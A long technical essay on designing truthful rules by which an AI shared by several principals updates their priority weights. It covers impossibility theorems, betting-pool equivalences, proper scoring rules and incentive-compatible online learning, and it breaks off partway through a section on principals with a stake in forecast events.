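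With more principals, the AI can divide the states into blocks and assign a different pair of principals to each block, but it can't let one principal's report determine how two others share the rest. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol share three states. Alice gets whichever state she calls most likely, and a fixed rotation assigns the other two to Bob and Carol. She gives the states probabilities of 52%, 12% and 36%, likes Bob's favourite outcome almost as much as her own and gets nothing from Carol's. If she honestly names the first state, Bob gets the second and Carol the third, and her expected utility is 0.64. If she names the third, Bob gets the first and Carol the second, and her expected utility is 0.88.

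Bahel and Sprumont conclude that no truthful rule is Pareto-optimal in advance, though a plain dictatorship is an exception, because any change would make the dictator worse off. The problem with every other rule of this kind appears when Alice gets her way in some states and Bob in the rest. Both would rather have the near-perfect compromise, outcome b, in every state, unless one of them thinks their own states are at least 99% likely. Critch and Russell's formula always delivers a policy that is Pareto-optimal in advance according to the reports, so where this theorem applies, no starting weights that give both principals a say can make the formula truthful.

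### Where the theorem applies

One attempt at a truthful rule that sometimes splits the cake has the robot split it by default and make the colour bet only if Alice and Bob both say they prefer the bet. If everyone knows that each of them simply wants more cake, neither can gain by lying, because the proposal is fixed and a lie could only block a bet they want or allow one they don't. With their original beliefs, both accept the bet and expect 27. If each is 60% sure, both decline it and keep their 20.

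The veto rule is truthful and still compromises. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers an AI that must handle any tastes, including generous or peculiar ones. For those tastes, the veto rule isn't unanimous. If Alice and Bob both wanted Bob to have the whole cake, the robot might still split it.

Suppose we patch the rule so that whenever Alice and Bob name the same favourite outcome, the robot carries it out. Alice would most like Bob to have the cake (worth 30 to her), then to have it herself (20), then to see it cut (0). Bob would most like Alice to have it (30), then to split it (20), then to have it all himself (0). If both are honest, their favourites differ and the robot offers the bet. Bob is 90% sure the cake is green, in which case the bet would give him all of it, so he vetoes the bet. The robot then cuts the cake, which is worth 0 to Alice. If she had pretended to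 want the cake herself, she would have matched Bob's favourite and received the cake, worth 20 to her. The theorem implies that under every such patch, someone can gain by lying in some case.

The theorem's scope therefore depends on what the AI is for. Two countries that share an AI may have almost any preferences about trade, borders or the climate, so the theorem applies to them fairly directly. It doesn't apply to principals who are known to want as much as possible of one resource. Bahel and Sprumont leave open a similar case, in which shareholders all prefer higher profits but disagree about how to get them.

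The theorem also needs at least three outcomes, since with two outcomes and an odd number of principals a majority vote is truthful and treats everyone alike. It assumes that nobody's preferences contain ties and that the AI can choose any outcome in any state. The 2020 paper extends the result to outcomes that are available only in some states. The menu and the swap then work only among states with the same outcomes available. An AI that must act before it knows which state it is in faces a further restriction that neither version covers. The model also assumes that nobody can change which state occurs.

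The veto rule also misses deals that both people would prefer, even when they only want cake. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green. Bob expects 18 from the bet, so he vetoes it and each gets 20. The robot could instead toss a coin between the bet and a second plan, in which it splits a red cake and gives Bob all of a green one. Alice would then expect 22.5 and Bob 22. But to find such deals, the robot has to know how confident each of them is, which again gives them a reason to lie about it.

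### Treating principals alike

All the rules in the 2020 theorem assign roles to particular people, so somebody has to decide in advance that Alice starts with green or that Bob picks from the menu. *Anonymous and Strategy-Proof Voting under Subjective Expected Utility Preferences* (Bahel, 2024) concludes from this that no truthful and unanimous rule is also anonymous, where a rule is anonymous if swapping the names on the reports would not change the outcome. This would probably matter to equal partners, though it may not matter to principals who have negotiated unequal weights.

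Bahel's remedy is to weaken unanimity. The AI fixes a shortlist of outcomes for each state, and has to respect a unanimous favourite only if its outcome in every state is on that state's shortlist. Bahel shows that every truthful and anonymous rule of this kind divides the states into groups and decides each group separately. In each group, either the outcome is fixed or people vote between two outcomes, and there are four types of two-outcome vote.

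One type can be illustrated by ten friends planning a reunion, who must choose between the beach and an amusement park without knowing whether the day will be sunny or cloudy. Each says which they prefer. If at least seven choose the beach, they go there whatever the weather, and if at most three do, they go to the park whatever the weather. If four, five or six choose the beach, all ten vote again, between "beach if cloudy, park if sunny" and the reverse. The first plan needs at least six votes to win.

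In the second vote, a friend who prefers the beach votes for the beach in whichever weather they think more likely, and a friend who prefers the park does the same for the park. In the first vote, a beach lover who claimed to prefer the park could only make the park more likely. They also wouldn't gain from being counted with the park lovers in the second vote, because every vote counts equally there. The rule therefore uses beliefs, treats everyone alike and never rewards lying. However, it can only choose from the shortlist, so if all ten friends wanted a movie marathon, they would still end up at the beach or the park.

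### Dividing a resource is running a betting pool

Different theorems apply when everyone wants more of the same thing. Suppose an AI has one unit of a resource, such as computing time, to divide after it learns which state has occurred. Each principal's utility is proportional to their share, and the resource is equally useful in every state. Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan proved in *An Equivalence between Wagering and Fair-Division Mechanisms* (2019) that dividing the resource is mathematically the same problem as running a betting pool.

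In a pool, each principal stakes some money and reports probabilities, and the organiser pays the money out once the state is known. A bet can be thought of as a bundle of *securities*, each of which pays $1 if one particular state occurs and nothing otherwise. A share of the AI's resource in state s behaves like a holding of the securities that pay in state s. To translate, let W be the total staked and let A_i(s) be the share that principal i gets in state s. The matching payout is

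B_i(s) = W × A_i(s)

The proof only has to show that each property still holds after multiplying by W. The shares in a state add up to at most 1 exactly when the payouts add up to at most W, so the AI never promises more than it has and the pool never needs a subsidy. A principal's expected payout is W times their expected share, so a lie that raises one raises the other, and a truthful rule for dividing the resource is also a truthful rule for betting. A principal who staked w_i expects at least that much back exactly when they expect at least w_i/W of the resource, which is their starting priority weight. If the AI hands out everything, any trade of shares that would please both sides is also a bet that would please them both.

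An AI that updates people's weights by Bayes' rule and shares the resource in proportion to those weights is in effect running a racetrack betting pool. When state s occurs, a principal with prior weight w who gave s the probability R gets w × R divided by the mixture forecast for s. A racetrack pool, which divides all the money among those who backed the winner, would pay out the same proportions if each principal spread a stake of w over the horses in line with their stated probabilities.

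Because of the correspondence, results from one field can be used in the other. For example, *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026) draws on truthful betting rules to divide ordinary items.

### Four conditions that conflict

Freeman, Pennock and Vaughan (2017) proved in *The Double Clinching Auction for Wagering* that no betting rule can be truthful, efficient, able to run without a subsidy and worth joining all at once. A rule is efficient if no further bet would suit the principals once the AI has assigned the payouts, and it is worth joining if each principal expects to get back at least their stake.

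A small example shows how the conditions conflict. Alice and Bob have equal stakes, the state is red or green, and the AI hands out the whole resource. Whenever Alice gives red a higher probability than Bob does, efficiency requires that she get all of the resource in red or that he get all of it in green. Otherwise both would gain by trading some of her green share for some of his red share.

Suppose first that Bob puts red at 50% and Alice puts it higher. Bob must get everything in green. If Alice takes all of red, he needs all of green to expect his half, and if she doesn't, efficiency gives him all of green anyway. Any share of red he also gets can't depend on the number Alice states, because she would state whichever number made it smallest. But if Alice is barely above 50%, she needs practically all of red to expect her half, so Bob's share of red must be zero whatever number above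 50% she states.

Now suppose Alice says 90% and Bob says 60%. By Bob's stated beliefs, all of green is worth only 0.4 to him, less than the 0.5 he must get, so Alice can't have all of red. Efficiency then gives Bob all of green, and he needs at least a sixth of red to reach 0.5. So if Bob really believes 50%, he does better by saying 60%. He keeps all of green, gains at least a sixth of red and raises his expected share from 0.5 to at least 0.58.

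This argument assumes that the AI hands out the whole resource, while the theorem also covers rules that hold some back. Both assume that half of the resource is worth half as much as all of it, which isn't true of Alice and Bob's cake. But they still apply to any rule meant to work for principals with any attitude to risk, because such a rule has to work for principals who are indifferent to risk.

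### Whether a lottery escapes

Chen, Liu and Wang (2018), in *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that the theorem covers only deterministic rules, and offer randomised rules that meet all four conditions. The simplest starts from a truthful betting rule that isn't efficient. The organiser gives each principal lottery tickets in proportion to what that rule would have paid them, then draws one ticket and pays its owner the whole pool. Everyone's expected payout stays the same, so the rule is still truthful and worth joining.

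The rule is efficient only in an unusual sense. Chen and colleagues count a rule as Pareto-optimal if, whenever two principals' forecasts differ, at least one of them might lose their entire stake. Their reasoning is that people with nothing guaranteed have nothing left to bet, but these people still have tickets they could bet.

Suppose Alice and Bob each stake 15, and she is 90% sure of red while he is 90% sure of green. A standard truthful rule built on proper scoring pays 21 to whoever was right and 9 to the other, so each expects 19.8. Under the lottery, whoever was right holds 70% of the tickets, and each still expects 19.8. If Alice gave Bob all her tickets for green in return for all his for red, each would expect 27. The lottery therefore misses the same gain from trade as the rule it started from, 7.2 for each of them.

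Randomisation doesn't help if efficiency means that no other arrangement would raise one principal's expected utility without lowering another's. The small case above already allows for it, since Bob's sixth of red could instead be a one-in-six chance of getting all of it. In *Efficient Mechanisms without Money*, Garg and Psomas (2022) proved a stronger result for two people dividing two or more items. Even with randomisation, every truthful and efficient rule is a dictatorship, in which one person gets everything they value at all. Their proof doesn't assume that the rule is worth joining.

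Lotteries also help little when an AI chooses among outcomes that affect everyone. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* describes Gibbard's 1977 result that the only truthful rules that never pick an outcome everyone likes less than another are *random dictatorships*. In a random dictatorship, the AI picks a principal at random, with fixed probabilities, and carries out that person's favourite outcome. Equal probabilities would treat everyone alike, but the AI could still never choose the compromise worth 0.99 to both.

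Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the ticket lottery makes payouts vary widely and leaves everyone but the winner with nothing. They suggest running it only some of the time, and they also designed a gentler version that scores each principal against a randomly altered copy of the outcome. The lottery may be fine for friends betting small sums, but two governments are unlikely to hand a shared AI to whichever wins a draw.

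### Which condition to give up

A subsidy is the least promising concession because priority weights sum to one. An outside sponsor can't add to that total, as it could with a pool of computing time or money.

If a rule isn't "worth joining", a principal may expect less than their starting share and prefer to build their own AI, which is the outcome Critch wanted to avoid. But the expected loss can be tiny. Freeman and colleagues ran several truthful rules on forecasts from an online contest covering 1,643 American football games, with 64 to 1,574 forecasters per game and equal stakes for everyone. The table shows the averages, with each forecaster's return calculated from their own beliefs.

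| Truthful rule | Expected return per $1 staked | Share of the pool handed out | Forecasters who expect to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based betting | $1.09 | 100% | None |
| Double clinching auction | $1.33 | 99.7% | None |
| Strong demand matching | $1.33 | 99.9% | 4.2% |
| Partial allocation | $0.49 | 36.9% | 99.5% |

Strong demand matching sets prices at which each forecaster can spend their whole budget on the one security they find the best value. It leaves no side bets to make, and the few forecasters who expect a loss expect it to be about a tenth of a cent per dollar. It avoids Garg and Psomas's dictatorship by leaving a small part of the pool unallocated. It works best when there are many more people than states to bet on, but a shared AI would more likely have a handful of principals and an enormous number of possible states. The only known way to give principals unequal weights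 under this rule is to enter each of them several times.

In *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012) introduced partial allocation, a rule that keeps people honest by discarding part of what each would have received. It guarantees everyone at least 1/e, or about 37%, of what they would get from a standard fair division. They also proved that no truthful rule can guarantee everyone more than half of that amount.

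Principals could instead settle for a weaker kind of truthfulness. So far, honesty has had to be the best policy whatever the others report. *Getting More by Knowing Less* (2023) requires only that honesty be best on average, given what each person knows about the others' likely preferences, and finds that fair and efficient rules for dividing indivisible goods then become possible. But this requires principals to be unsure about each other, which Critch and Russell's assumption of common knowledge rules out. The designer would also need a reasonable model of what the principals might believe. A common model in the fair-division literature treats everyone's values as independent draws from the same distribution, which is a poor description of two rival governments.

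That leaves efficiency. The double clinching auction gives up only a little of it, but works only for events with two possible outcomes. Score-based betting handles any number of outcomes and any starting weights. It also makes honesty strictly better than lying, whereas some lies leave the liar no worse off under the auction. But the principals bet very little under score-based betting, and their expected gain is 9 cents on the dollar, compared with 33 under the auction. With only two principals there may be no alternative. *An Equivalence Between Fair Division and Wagering Mechanisms* (2024) shows that, under mild technical conditions, every truthful rule for two people that wastes nothing is a form of score-based betting.

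## Updating weights with proper scoring rules

Score-based betting uses a *scoring rule*, a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The rule is *proper* if no report gives forecasters a higher expected score than reporting what they believe, and *strictly proper* if every other report gives a lower one. According to Witkowski and colleagues, meteorologists developed the first proper scoring rules in the 1950s to keep forecasters honest and to compare them. When an AI uses such a rule to update priority weights, people can best gain weight by reporting their beliefs honestly.

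### Which scores reward honesty

The best-known proper rule is the *quadratic score*, or Brier score. A report of R earns

1 − (x − R)²

where x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The score runs from 0, for certainty in the wrong outcome, to 1, for certainty in the right one. A forecaster who believes that the event has probability P expects a score of

1 − P(1 − P) − (R − P)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when R equals P. Misreporting therefore lowers the expected score by the square of the difference between R and P. Someone who believes 60% expects a score of 0.76 from reporting 60%, 0.75 from reporting 50% and 0.60 from reporting 100%.

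The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. It is also strictly proper, but it has no lower limit, so a forecast of zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity.

The *linear score* is the probability a person reported for the outcome that occurred, and it is not proper. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a score of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from reporting 60%, and 0.60 from reporting 100%. The expected score is a straight line in the report R, so the best report is always at one end of the range.

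The Bayesian update multiplies each principal's weight by their linear score, the probability they gave to the outcome that occurred, and then rescales the weights. If we treat expected weight before rescaling as the reward, the update rewards principals by this score, which is why those with little weight exaggerate. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found the same exaggeration in a learning algorithm that uses the *absolute loss*, the gap between forecast and outcome. One minus that gap is the linear score.

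### Turning scores into weights

Multiplying each weight by its owner's quadratic score and then rescaling still rewards misreporting, because the total used to rescale the weights again varies with the outcome. Suppose a principal with a weight of 0.1 believes that an event is 60% likely, and a rival with the remaining 0.9 says 90%. The rival scores 0.99 if the event occurs and only 0.19 if it does not. A good score therefore gains the principal more weight if the event does not occur, and the principal maximizes their expected weight by reporting about 36%.

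Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008) discuss this version in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* because it allows large winnings. They acknowledge that it is not truthful, but expect it to be nearly so in a large group, where one person hardly affects the total. That seems too hopeful, because the total still differs between outcomes even if the principal has no effect on it. As the principal's weight shrinks towards zero, the best report in this example falls to 22%.

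Their main proposal subtracts instead of dividing. The *score-based weight update* gives principal i

new weight = w_i × (1 + own score − weighted average score)

where the scores come from a strictly proper rule and lie between 0 and 1. The new weights sum to one without rescaling, because the amounts above and below the average cancel.

A principal maximizes their expected new weight by reporting honestly. The weighted average includes the principal's own score with weight w_i, so the expected new weight is w_i × (1 + (1 − w_i) × expected own score − a term that depends only on the rivals). The principal's report affects only the expected own score, which is highest under a strictly proper rule when the report is honest.

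The table returns to the principal who has a weight of 0.1, believes 60% and faces a rival at 50%.

| Report | Expected weight, Bayesian update | Expected weight, score-based update |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.100 | 0.1000 |
| 60% (honest) | 0.103 | 0.1009 |
| 100% | 0.109 | 0.0865 |

Under the score-based update, the principal's expected weight is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × (0.76 − 0.75)) = 0.1009 if they report honestly and 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × (0.60 − 0.75)) = 0.0865 if they claim certainty. Claiming certainty was the lie that gained them the most weight under the Bayesian update, but it now loses them about a seventh of their weight.

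*An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2014) shows that with the quadratic score, the update amounts to a separate bet between each pair of principals. The price is halfway between their forecasts, and the bet's size is proportional to their disagreement and to both of their weights. Here, the principal in effect bets on the event at a price of 55%, gaining 0.0081 if it occurs and losing 0.0099 if it does not. A more extreme report would enlarge the bet but worsen the price, and the two effects balance exactly at the honest report.

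### What else the rule guarantees

Lambert and colleagues wanted a betting rule that needs no outside money, and they proved that this one has seven properties. Among other things, it is truthful, keeps the total weight constant, and treats principals the same regardless of name. An honest principal never expects to lose weight, whatever the others report. If a change of report raises one principal's expected weight, it raises nobody else's.

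Under this rule, a principal also can't gain weight by splitting into several that give the same forecast. Suppose a country with a weight of 0.1 registers two of its ministries as separate principals with 0.05 each, and both give the same forecast as the country would have. The weighted average score stays the same, so each ministry's weight changes by the same proportion as the country's would have, and together they end up with the weight the country would have had. The split doesn't affect anyone else's weight either. An earlier scheme by Kilgour and Gerchak, which compared each forecaster with the plain average of the others, lacked this protection.

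The seventh property, that a larger wager means a larger expected gain or loss, does not carry over to priority weights. It holds when one bettor wagers more and the other wagers stay the same. When weights sum to one, a larger weight for one principal leaves the rivals with less weight to lose. With the quadratic score and two principals, an honest principal expects to gain w(1 − w)(P − Q)², where w is its weight, P is its forecast and Q is the rival's forecast. This gain is largest when w is one half.

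Among rules whose payouts vary smoothly with the reports, only this kind keeps the total stake constant, ignores names, rewards truthful reports, gives no advantage to anyone who splits into several identities, and never lets one principal's better report help another. A designer who wants all five properties can choose only which proper score to use.

Lambert and colleagues add that a group maximises its total expected weight only if every member is honest, which is true when the members share one belief but not when they disagree. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each have a third of the weight and put the chance of red at 90%, 10% and 50%. Whichever colour comes up, Alice's and Bob's scores add up to 1.18, while Carol scores 0.75. Carol's weight therefore rises from 0.333 to 0.369, and the other two lose that weight between them. Neither Alice nor Bob can expect to gain by lying alone, but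 if both told the AI 50% and settled their own bet privately, they could keep the weight they now lose to Carol.

The 2008 proof treats the rivals' reports as fixed, which suits Critch and Russell's assumption that the principals have nothing left to learn from one another. In their 2014 paper, Lambert and colleagues found that bettors who learn from each other may slightly misreport their beliefs, because the total amount wagered can be a clue to the outcome. Priority weights always add up to one, so their total gives no such clue. Even if Alice suspects that Bob knows the answer, she still does best to state her own probability, because her report and his enter her expected weight as separate terms.

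### The bets that do not happen

To keep reports honest, the score-based update keeps the stakes small. A principal's weight can at most double after one event, however bold and correct the forecast, whereas under the Bayesian update it can grow a hundredfold. In the example above, the principal who believes 60% and the rival who believes 50% would both want to bet ten times as much at the same 55% odds. The principal has enough weight to cover the larger bet, and each side would expect to gain about 0.009 instead of 0.0009. The score-based update doesn't allow this larger bet, as we would expect from the impossibility theorem for truthful betting.

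The quadratic score works worst for rare events. Suppose two principals each have a weight of 0.5, and one gives a disaster a probability of 1% while the other gives it 0.01%. If the disaster happens, the Bayesian update raises the first principal's weight to 0.99. The quadratic score raises it only to 0.505, because both forecasts were almost equally far from the outcome. This is a serious weakness for an AI that must decide whom to trust about catastrophes.

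The logarithmic score would separate the two forecasts, but it can subtract an unlimited amount, which could make a weight negative. In a related result, Witkowski and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, no truthful contest with a single prize can always favour the forecaster who is more accurate by an unbounded score such as the logarithmic one.

As a compromise, the AI can accept only forecasts between, say, one in a million and 999,999 in a million. The logarithmic score then has a floor, so the AI can rescale it to run from 0 to 1. After the disaster, the first principal's weight would rise to 0.58. But bets on ordinary events shrink further. For forecasts of 60% and 50%, the expected gain is about a seventh of what the quadratic score gives.

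Lambert and colleagues (2008) suggest two other ways to raise the stakes. In one, a coin toss decides between the usual score and a cruder one that gives 1 to forecasts on the right side of 50% and 0 to those on the wrong side. The cruder score is still proper, though not strictly, so the mixture still rewards truthful forecasts, and a weak principal on the wrong side can lose nearly everything. The other method uses half of the participants' forecasts to choose a score that is most sensitive where forecasts are likely to fall, then applies it to the other half. This method needs many participants, because with only two principals each half contains one person, who has nobody to bet against.

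### When more weight does not mean more cake

The proof shows that honesty maximises expected weight, but not that honesty gets Alice the most cake. Suppose she and Bob start with equal weights and their original beliefs about the cake. If both are honest, the score-based update gives a weight of 0.7 to whoever was right and 0.3 to the other. Since 0.7 is above the two-thirds threshold, the original bet goes ahead and each expects 27.

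But Alice can do better by reporting 70%. If the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.68, which is still enough for the robot to give her all of it. If the cake is green, her weight is 0.38 instead of 0.3, and the robot gives her half. She expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, the same as she got from her best lie under the Bayesian update. Any report between about 63% and 82% has the same effect. If Bob does the same, they are back at 20 each.

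As before, extra weight helps Alice only when it takes her past a threshold. Under the score-based update, principals report honestly only if their utility increases linearly with their weight.

### Control by lottery

The AI can produce that straight line by holding a lottery after the update. It draws one principal, with probabilities equal to the weights, and acts for that principal alone. Alice's expected utility is then her weight times the value to her of being in control, plus the remaining probability times the value to her of someone else being in control. With two principals, this is linear in her weight if she has no stake in the event itself.

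The lottery also removes the problem of different attitudes to risk. Whether Alice avoids risk or enjoys it, if there are only two results, she can only try to make the better one more likely. Witkowski and colleagues point out that forecasters need not even maximise expected utility, as long as they prefer a higher chance of winning to a lower one.

With three principals, Alice may much prefer Bob to Carol if she is not in charge herself. Under the score-based update, a higher score for Alice takes weight from Bob and Carol in proportion to what each holds. Her report cannot change the ratio of Bob's weight to Carol's, so she cannot use it to favour Bob, and reporting honestly is still her best strategy.

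However, as in the ticket lottery of Chen and colleagues, Alice and Bob each expect 19.8 from the lottery, slightly less than the 20 they would get from an even split. If each were only 60% sure, they would each expect 15.3. The lottery makes more sense when compromise is impossible. If the robot cannot cut the cake, the alternative is a fair coin toss, from which each would expect only 15.

Using the lottery only occasionally does not help much. If Alice falsely reports 82%, she loses less than 0.05 when the lottery decides and gains 2 when the robot maximises the weighted sum. The lottery would have to settle about 98% of decisions before honesty became her better choice. The AI also can't make the lottery less all-or-nothing by drawing a new winner every day. Over many days each principal's share of control becomes predictable, and someone who values the first few days in charge more than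 later ones no longer has utility that is linear in weight, which honest reporting relies on here. A single draw has to settle everything the principals care about.

### Contests with a single prize

Witkowski and colleagues use the same device for forecasting contests with one winner. They proved that no contest without randomness can make honest reporting strictly best, because such a contest has only finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports.

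Their solution for a single event starts every entrant with an equal chance of winning, then adjusts that chance according to how far the entrant's score is above or below the average score of the others. In the case described earlier, where a forecaster who believes 80% faces a rival who reports 90%, exaggerating no longer helps. The first forecaster has a 50.5% chance of winning if they report honestly and a 48.5% chance if they claim certainty.

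With these numbers, the better forecaster wins only slightly more often than the worse one, which is a drawback. With n entrants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. Witkowski and colleagues proved that, for two forecasters and one event, a truthful contest can't do better under mild conditions unless it sometimes favours the less accurate forecaster.

With more events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win the prize, but this can take many events. If one of two forecasters has an expected quadratic score that is 0.01 higher, that forecaster wins each lottery with a probability of 50.5% and needs roughly 27,000 events to have a 95% chance of winning the prize.

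A shared AI that adopted this contest would have to give up its negotiated weights. Suppose that two principals start with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, their forecasts are always identical, and each lottery follows those weights. After 100 events, the principal with the smaller weight has only about a 2% chance of having won the most lotteries, so counting wins gives the other principal almost complete control.

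### Learning from a long run of events

An AI that updates people's weights many times over several years needs a way to measure whether it is giving weight to the right people. Research on learning from experts uses *regret*, the AI's total loss minus the total loss of the single forecaster who turned out best. With the quadratic score, the loss on each event is one minus the score. An algorithm has *no regret* if its average regret per event shrinks towards zero. Regret measures how accurate the AI's forecasts are, not whether the principals got the bets they wanted.

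Roughgarden and Schrijvers studied what happens to regret when forecasters are selfish, meaning that they care about their weights. If the quadratic loss measures success, the standard algorithm needs no change, at least for forecasters who care about their unscaled weight. The absolute loss is harder because it gives selfish forecasters a reason to report 0 or 100%. An algorithm that uses no randomness can keep its loss to about twice the best forecaster's if forecasters are honest, but the standard version may lose four times as much as the best forecaster if they are selfish. A truthful version based on another proper score reduces this to about 3.4 times, and a randomised one to 2.62. They also proved that, under mild conditions, no algorithm, truthful or not, can make the regret vanish with selfish forecasters and the absolute loss.

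Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, objected to the use of unscaled weights. Doubling everybody's unscaled weight gives nobody more influence, so they assumed that forecasters want a larger share. Their algorithm is the score-based weight update with a smaller step:

new weight = w_i × (1 + η × (own score − weighted average score))

Here η is at most one half. The full update cuts a forecaster's weight too much after a single mistake. If a forecaster with a weight of 0.1 scores 0 while everyone else scores 1, their weight would fall to 0.01. With η = 0.1, it falls only to 0.091, and the forecaster can recover.

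The proof that regret stays small uses the fact that no weight can exceed 1. Suppose there are K forecasters with equal starting weights and T events. The best forecaster's final weight is 1/K multiplied by one factor for each event, and that product is at most 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the sum contains the regret. The result is that regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηT. A small η makes the first term large because the AI learns slowly, and a large one makes the second term large because the AI overreacts. The best balance is η = √(ln K / T), which gives

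regret ≤ 2√(T ln K)

For two forecasters and 10,000 events, this is about 167, or 0.017 per event. But η is then only 0.008, so the already small bets between principals shrink to less than a hundredth of their size. The small η that makes the AI a reliable judge of forecasters over many events also leaves Alice and Bob with almost nothing to gain from any one event.

Freeman and colleagues tested the truthful algorithm on forecasts of American football games from the website FiveThirtyEight. In the 2018–2019 season, 15,702 people took part and 302 of them forecast all 267 games. For each group size they tested, the researchers drew ten random groups from those 302 and ran every algorithm 50 times on each group. The truthful algorithm had almost the same regret as the standard algorithm it most resembles. Hedge, a standard algorithm that is particularly good with the quadratic loss, beat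 both, but it does not guarantee honest reporting. The results for the next season were nearly the same.

This is good evidence that truthfulness reduces accuracy only slightly when the forecasts are the same. It does not test whether the algorithm makes people more honest, because every algorithm received the same forecasts, which people had already submitted to a contest with a public leaderboard.

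### When the AI hears from one principal at a time

Asking every principal about every event may be too slow or expensive. The AI could instead consult one principal per event, chosen by a lottery according to the weights, but it would never learn the others' forecasts. To be fair to principals it seldom consults, it has to count their observed losses more heavily, which can make the updates too large. Freeman and colleagues prevented this by sometimes ignoring the weights and choosing a forecaster uniformly at random. Their version is truthful, but they could guarantee only that regret after T events grows no faster than T^(2/3), whereas a bound proportional to √T is possible with honest forecasters. Ignoring constants, the bounds after a million events are 10,000 for their version and 1,000 with honest forecasters.

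Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, constructed sequences of losses on which this algorithm does that badly, so no better proof could give it a stronger guarantee. Zimmert and Marinov (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, reached regret of about √(KT) with a better algorithm, which slightly reduces the recorded losses of forecasters whom the AI rarely selects. They also designed a separate algorithm that avoids the inflated losses. Both are truthful because each new weight is a linear function of the forecaster's loss, which a proper score makes smallest, on average, for an honest report. Requiring truthfulness therefore need not add much more regret when the AI hears from only one principal at a time.

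### Principals who look further ahead

All these algorithms are designed for forecasters who care only about their influence after the next event. A government that shares an AI will surely look further ahead, and then the score-based update no longer quite rewards honest reports. Freeman and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and two events. The first forecaster believes the first event has a 70% chance of happening and the second a 60% chance, while the second forecaster reports 40% and then 0%. The first forecaster expects to gain weight on the second event, and would gain most if they went into it with a weight near one half. To keep their weight near there, they move their first report towards the second forecaster's.

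The incentive to misreport is tiny, since the best first report is 69.4% instead of 70% with η at its maximum of one half, and 69.98% with η = 0.1. Freeman and colleagues did not know whether the misreports could be larger in other cases. They also proposed an algorithm that holds a lottery for each past event and follows whoever has won most often. Forecasters who look ahead have no incentive to misreport to this algorithm. However, the researchers could not prove that its regret vanishes, and it did worse than the score-based update on the football data when there were many forecasters.

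One approach accepts a small amount of lying. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) summarises a result from *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021). Under Hedge, even forecasters who care about all later rounds do best to report within about 1/√T of their true beliefs, and regret still grows only as √(T ln K). Sadeghi and Fazel also studied an AI that selects several forecasters at once. Their method adds random noise to each forecaster's record and picks the forecasters with the best resulting records. Honesty is approximately the best strategy with some kinds of noise, but not with normally distributed noise.

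Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first algorithm that is exactly truthful for forecasters who look ahead and also has no regret. Before each event, the AI discards all penalty points and draws new ones. For every past event, it picks one forecaster at random and gives them a point with a probability of 1/2 plus a quarter of their loss on that event. It then follows the forecaster with the fewest points. An honest report minimises a forecaster's chance of a penalty on each event, and so maximises their chance of being followed at any later time.

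The method uses penalties instead of prizes because they make the process more stable. A leader keeps the lead unless the AI happens to draw their name. The AI draws only one forecaster per event. Separate draws for everybody would use more information and reduce regret, but honesty would then provably no longer always be best. The regret is at most proportional to √(TK) × log T. With 100 forecasters, √K is 10, compared with 2.1 for the √(ln K) in the earlier bound, so requiring exact honesty raises the regret bound a lot in a large group and fairly little in a small one.

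| Work | What forecasters want | What the guarantee assumes about beliefs | Growth of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughgarden and Schrijvers | Unscaled weight after the next event | No independence between events | Does not vanish with absolute loss |
| Freeman and colleagues, score-based update | Share of weight after the next event | No independence between events; others' reports held fixed | √(T ln K) |
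| Zimmert and Marinov | Selection for the next event | No independence between events | √(KT) |
| *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* | Selection at any later events | A fixed view of others' reports; honesty is only approximate | √(T ln K) |
| Komiyama and colleagues | Selection at any later events | Each event, and others' reports on it, independent of all other events | √(TK) × log T |

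The assumption in the last row is called *belief independence*. Alice may think that Bob knows more than she does about a particular event, but she must not think that his success on one event is evidence about his success on the next. Komiyama and colleagues explain why they need this assumption. Suppose Alice believes that if Bob does badly on the first event, he will do badly on all of them, and that otherwise she has no chance of beating him. Her first report then matters only if Bob does badly on the first event. If he has reported 90%, he does badly only if the event does not occur, so she should report a probability close to zero even if she thinks the event is likely.

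Belief independence is hard to reconcile with Critch and Russell's principals, who update their beliefs as the AI observes the world. The two principals on the frozen lake would satisfy it, because each had a fixed opinion about how often the agent slips. A principal who was unsure whether the ice was slippery would not, since each slip would make the next seem more likely. The regret bound also assumes that all outcomes and beliefs are fixed before the first forecast, so it does not cover principals who can influence the events they forecast.

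## When a principal has a stake in the event being forecast

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best way to gain weight on average, but a principal may need weight more in some circumstances than in others. A principal has a *stake* in an event if they care whether it occurs, or if influence over the AI matters more to them when it does. A principal with a stake can do better by misreporting, even under a strictly proper score.

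### Influence that is worth more when it rains

Suppose two farming regions, Lowland and Highland, share an AI that manages their water. Lowland floods easily, so each unit of weight is worth twice as much to it when it rains. It believes rain is 60% likely, and the AI uses the score-based weight update. Let P_s be the probability Lowland gives to state s (rain or dry), and v_s the value of a unit of weight in that state. Leaving out the terms its report can't affect, Lowland wants to maximise

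Σ P_s × v_s × (score in state s)

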